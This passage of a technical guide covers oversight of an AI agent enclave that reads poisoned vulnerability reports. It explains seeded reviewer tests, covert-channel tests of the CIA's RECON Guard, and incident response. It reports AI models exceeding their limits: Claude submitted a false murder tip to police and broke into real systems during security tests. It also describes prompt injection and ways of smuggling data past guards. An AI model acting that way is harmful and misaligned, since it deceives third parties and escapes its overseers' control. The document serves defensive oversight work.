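When a mistake could do serious harm, the best choice is to have a colleague read the report for the approver, so that the person exposed to the attacker's text has no power to approve. The approver writes the questions before the colleague opens the report, for example "How does an attacker reach this flaw?" The colleague reads a plain-text copy on a computer that holds no signing key, and gives short answers that cite the passage each one comes from. The colleague should not add a recommendation, since that would pass on the attacker's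 argument from a more trusted source.

An organisation can't do this for all 80 of the enclave's daily prose reports. For the less serious ones, the reviewer can record a first judgement and then read the original as plain text. The reviewer still sees the attacker's text, but only after making that judgement, and a bad report of this kind does limited damage.

### Reviewing prose that only informs a commander

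Suppose a prose report tells a commander that the flaw in the mail server is hard to exploit, so the server can stay in service during next week's exercise. No program can compute how reading this will affect the commander, but the reviewer can ask which decision the report might change and what would happen if it were wrong. If this report is wrong, the base might run a vulnerable server for a week when it could have switched to a spare.

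Before opening the report, the reviewer lists the questions that decision depends on: how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether anyone has already used it, and whether the base can manage without the server. The reviewer needs to know only the report's subject to write this list, and it makes omissions much easier to notice. If the report never mentions existing attacks, for example, the second question stays unanswered.

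A reviewer with only six minutes should check the claim that would reverse the report's advice if it were false. For example, if the recommendation depends on an attacker needing physical access to the building, the reviewer should check that claim in the maker's notice and skip claims that are easier to check.

Numbers need particular care because even experts adjust towards them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first on their own and then with an AI's estimate. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, and further under time pressure. If a commander's staff would have put the risk of an attack at 40% and respond in the same way, an injected agent that writes "10%" could lower their estimate to about 25%. Staff should write down their own estimate first, or the reviewer can hold back a figure that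 has no source outside the enclave.

The reviewer should also attach a short note saying what they checked. It might read: "Need for physical access confirmed in the maker's notice. Other claims not checked. The original report is anonymous." A stamp saying only "approved" would suggest to the commander that someone had verified the whole report. If the commander then orders a network change, that change goes through its own review from the beginning, and the report can't serve as the outside source.

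## Testing the reviewers and handling a bad release

An accrediting officer, the official who decides whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable, can't tell from the approval rate whether release review works. Bad outputs are so rare that a perfect reviewer approves almost as many outputs as one who approves everything without reading it. A lower approval rate doesn't show that review works either, because a reviewer who refuses one output in 20 may be refusing the wrong ones.

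| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Seeded faults refused, divided by seeded faults shown | The seeds may be easier than real faults |
| False refusals | Good outputs refused, divided by good outputs shown | Somebody has to recheck the refusals to know which outputs were good |
| Time per item | Minutes from opening an output to deciding, for each kind of output | A window left open over lunch looks like careful reading |
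| Agreement | Of the outputs that at least one of two separate reviewers refused, the share that both refused | Both may miss the same fault |
| Faults found later | Bad releases discovered after approval, with the dates of release and discovery | The count is zero if nobody looks |

The officer has to read the first two measures together, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every seeded fault. The table uses an unusual definition of agreement because simple agreement is nearly always high. Two reviewers who each refuse 5% of outputs at random, without reading any, agree 90.5% of the time, but they both refuse only 2.6% of the outputs that either refuses.

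### Seeded tests at airports

A seeded test puts a known bad output in the queue to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using threat image projection. Software in the X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener either that the alarm they raised was for a test image or that they missed one.

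Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined how far such results can be trusted in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005). They advised airports to pool each screener's results until the sample is large enough and use a large library of threats that represents what screeners are supposed to find. They also advised adjusting for each picture's difficulty, which depends on things like the object's angle and the clutter around it. Otherwise, a screener who happened to get easy pictures looks better than one who got hard ones.

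High scores on projected images would not prove that a checkpoint works. US airports had used projected images for years when, in 2015, leaked results showed that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had taken mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered body scanners and searches as well as X-rays, so they don't measure how well screeners read images. But the testers could choose how to get the items through, as an attacker would.

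### Why 59 tests

If reviewers miss a share m of seeded faults, the chance that they catch n in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

For m = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.85%. A team that misses 5% or more of the seeds therefore has less than a 5% chance of catching all 59, so catching all 59 supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. At one seed each working day, the test takes 59 working days. Supporting a miss rate below 1% would require 299 catches in a row, which would take more than a year.

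The test is hard to pass, even for good reviewers. A team with a true miss rate of only 2% has a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without a miss. The officer can allow some misses if the test is longer.

| Misses allowed | Seeds needed to support a miss rate below 5% | Chance that a team with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% |

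The officer should pick a row before the test starts. If the officer plans to start with 59 and extend to 93 after a single miss, a team with a 5% miss rate passes about 7.5% of the time instead of under 5%. More extensions raise that chance further.

An older rule from the Director of Central Intelligence let an accrediting officer approve a system provisionally for 180 days and renew the approval once. After that, the officer had to accredit the system or shut it down. The 124-seed test would fit within one 180-day period, which has about 128 weekdays.

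These results apply only to the team as a whole and to the kind of output tested. If five reviewers share 59 seeds, each sees about 12, and catching all 12 is compatible with a miss rate as high as 22%. Catching every seed in prose reports is also no evidence that the team would catch a bad firewall change.

### What seeds cannot show

Seeded faults test reviewers only on the kinds of fault someone thought to include. A test full of leaked server names can't measure how reviewers respond to a true but one-sided report, like the one that recommended opening port 8443. Better seeds come from a separate team that attacks a copy of the enclave with poisoned vulnerability reports and keeps the most convincing bad outputs. These seeds are still limited by the team's skill, and a real attacker may be more skilled.

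Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeds. If the testing team writes them all, the seeds may repeat the same phrase or arrive at the same hour. To check for this, the team can ask someone outside the review to pick out the seeds from a mix of seeds and real outputs, without judging whether the outputs are safe. If that person does better than chance, the catch rate probably overstates how well reviewers catch real problems. The team should use each seed only once, because reviewers talk to one another.

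Seeding also makes faults more common, which should raise the catch rate because of the prevalence effect. One seed a day, among the 100 or so reports and changes that reviewers read, makes bad outputs six to 21 times as common as before. If the organisation tests for three months and then stops, it will have measured the catch rate under conditions that no longer exist. Permanent seeding keeps those conditions in place, and the extra practice helps the reviewers too.

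### Keeping test items from being acted on

A firewall change seeded to test the reviewers has to look real until they sign it, but it must never be released. The guard can keep a list of the seeded outputs' hashes, hidden from the reviewers, and block any approved output whose hash is on the list.

Since a list can fail, the change needs a second barrier. Trusted software can give each seed's approval a one-use number that the firewall has already recorded as used, so the firewall would reject the seed even if the guard let it through. Prose has no such barrier once an analyst reads it, so seeded leaks should use invented server names, and the testing team should account for every seed at the end of each day.

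The software should tell the reviewer that an item was a test as soon as the decision is in the log. Otherwise, a reviewer who has just caught what looks like an attack may phone the engineer or block an honest source. If no such message follows a refusal, reviewers have to treat the refusal as a real alarm.

### The RECON Guard tests

Seeds test only the reviewers, so the guard needs its own tests. The CIA's *RECON/Guard Confidence Tests* (1983) is a useful model. RECON was a classified CIA database the agency wanted to connect to an outside network. One part of the RECON Guard gave each releasable record an authenticator, a code calculated from the record and a secret key. Another part recalculated the code as the record left and blocked the record if the code was missing or wrong.

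The plan called for government staff to plant a "trap-door" program on the database's side and attack the guard from there. The program could change a single bit of a record, write a hidden message over the record's text, or try to signal to the outside through error messages. The plan set the criterion for passing each test in advance. In the signalling tests, for example, the guard had to cut the connection before the complete message got out.

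The cleverest test used only authentic records that were fit for release. The program would send 26 of them, one for each letter of the alphabet, and then repeat the 25th, 15th, 21st and so on to spell "YOU HAVE BEEN HAD". To pass, the guard had to shut down at the 27th record, the first repeat. In notes from the same month, this is described as one of the most formidable problems in connecting such a database, and scrambling the order of the records is the favoured defence.

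CIA security staff ran the tests between 14 May and 11 June 1984. Their final test plan included unplugging the alarm cable and cutting the power while a record was being sent. A draft memo then recommended certifying that the prototype had passed, although it did not include the detailed results, which were still marked as pending.

The staff had used a test database of only 2,000 records and a computer that imitated the outside network, and the memo called for extensive live testing before the guard protected real data. Its assessment also assumed that there was no known hostile program in the host system. An enclave's testers can't assume that, because an injected agent behaves much like a hostile program. They can still copy the method by replacing the agent with a program they control and giving it a test phrase to smuggle out.

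The CIA also acknowledged that the guard had no control over what happened to data before it entered RECON. If an official had wrongly marked a record as releasable, it would have left with a valid authenticator, and none of these tests would have caught the error.

### Re-reviewing what has already left

Reviewing released outputs again can reveal kinds of fault that nobody thought to seed. In the late 1990s, Congress ordered the US Energy Department to check declassified government files for nuclear weapons information that other agencies had released by mistake. By 2006, the department had surveyed more than 200 million pages and withdrawn 6,640 from public access, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. That is about one page in 30,000. The work cost $22 million, or roughly $3,300 per page withdrawn.

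The true error rate was probably higher than one in 30,000, since the second reviewers may not have read every page of the collections they surveyed and can miss things too. They can also withdraw records that should have stayed public. In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees government secrecy, audited 1,353 records that several agencies had pulled from the open shelves. It judged 24% of the withdrawals clearly inappropriate.

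Random re-review is a poor way to estimate a very low error rate. Suppose an organisation rechecks 1,000 approved outputs and finds nothing wrong. It can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below three in 1,000. In the running example, the rate before any review is one sixth of that, so the recheck would be likely to find nothing even if the reviewers had approved every output without reading it.

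It makes more sense to spend most of the effort on approvals where a fault is likely or would matter most, such as those that led to an action, relied on one anonymous source or took the reviewer 20 seconds. A small random sample is still worthwhile because it may reveal faults in approvals that meet none of these criteria.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic was using its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the site gave no description. Anthropic's instructions forbade actions such as logging in and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

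The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

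Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this case and the others it disclosed had minimal impact. The tip's minimal impact was partly luck, because it depended on a spam filter that Anthropic did not run. The case involved no enclave and no reported prompt injection, but the same delay would be just as serious for a return channel. At 400 outputs a day, the vulnerability enclave would release about 28,800 more outputs in 72 days, and any of them could repeat the fault.

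Detection time matters as much as the miss rate for any harm that lasts until somebody corrects it. On average, the number of bad releases still in effect is

bad releases per day × days until someone corrects each one.

If checks catch 90% of the 73 bad outputs a year, about seven get out. If each stays in effect for 72 days, one or two are in effect at any moment. If the organisation finds and corrects each within a day, a bad output is in effect on only about seven days a year. Halving the detection time helps as much as halving the number of misses, and may be much cheaper. This doesn't apply to leaks, which nobody can take back.

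The average detection time will be too low at first because it leaves out faults that nobody has found yet. The officer should also ask for the longest delay so far and the number of days it took to tell the recipients.

### After a bad release

Suppose the reviewers approve closing port 8080 on server 14, and the engineer who tests the change overlooks the intrusion monitor. Three days later, somebody notices that the monitor has received no alarms from that server.

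1. **Stop the channel.** The guard holds all outputs, including those that reviewers have already approved. Staff copy the enclave's records before restarting anything, since a restart may destroy evidence of the attack. Some of this can be automatic. After its own incidents, Anthropic deployed a classifier that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.
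2. **Reverse the action.** The engineer restores the old firewall rule and searches server 14's own logs for the three days when the monitor was blind. If the bad release was a leak, the owner of the secret changes whatever can still be changed, such as a password.
3. **Find every output from the same source material.** If a fresh copy of the model read each vulnerability report, this may be only a record, a prose report and a firewall change. If the agent kept a memory between reports, everything it wrote after reading the poisoned one is suspect. The search is possible only if the log links each output to what the agent had read.
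4. **Tell the recipients.** They need to know which outputs to stop using and what to look for. They may have copied a false statement into their own reports, where the enclave's staff can't see it. A warning should go out the same day, even if the investigation has barely begun.
5. **Re-examine past approvals.** Staff look for earlier releases with the same kind of fault, including other changes that cut off a monitor and other approvals that rested on the same argument.

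The last step is easy to do too narrowly. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of model activity for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during security tests and broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records that contained a fourth case, from January. Staff noticed the gap in August, while gathering records for an outside evaluator.

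Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as severe. Finding the known cases is a small seeded test of the search, but finding all four doesn't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the search misses about half of such cases.

### When to narrow or shut the channel

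The accrediting officer should set thresholds before the channel opens. After a bad release, the people who depend on the enclave will have good reasons for keeping the channel open, and an attacker may have timed the release for a week when they need it most. Narrowing the channel usually means letting out only the fixed-field records and holding back prose and configuration changes. The following thresholds would be reasonable starting points for the running example.

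| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers miss more seeds than the chosen test allows | Narrow the channel until the team passes a new test |
| The median time for a two-page report falls below two minutes | Cut the number of reports or add reviewers, and hold the excess in the queue |
| Reviewers approve a seed that would have opened a path into the network | Hold all changes of that kind until the team understands the miss |
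| Someone confirms a bad release | Stop the channel until staff have found every output from the same source |
| A second bad release follows within 30 days, or one goes unnoticed for more than a week | Shut the channel until the officer accredits it again |
| A seed reaches a privileged system | Shut the channel at once, because the guard itself has failed |

The first threshold doesn't require proof that the reviewers are bad, because an officer who waited for proof would keep a failing channel open for months. A team with a true miss rate of 5% will miss three seeds in 59 on average, and it would take about seven misses to be confident that the rate is higher than 5%.

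The officer also needs a condition for reopening. After the Philadelphia case, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). For an enclave, the officer should define "reliably" numerically, for example by requiring that all of 59 new seeds modelled on the fault that got out be caught.
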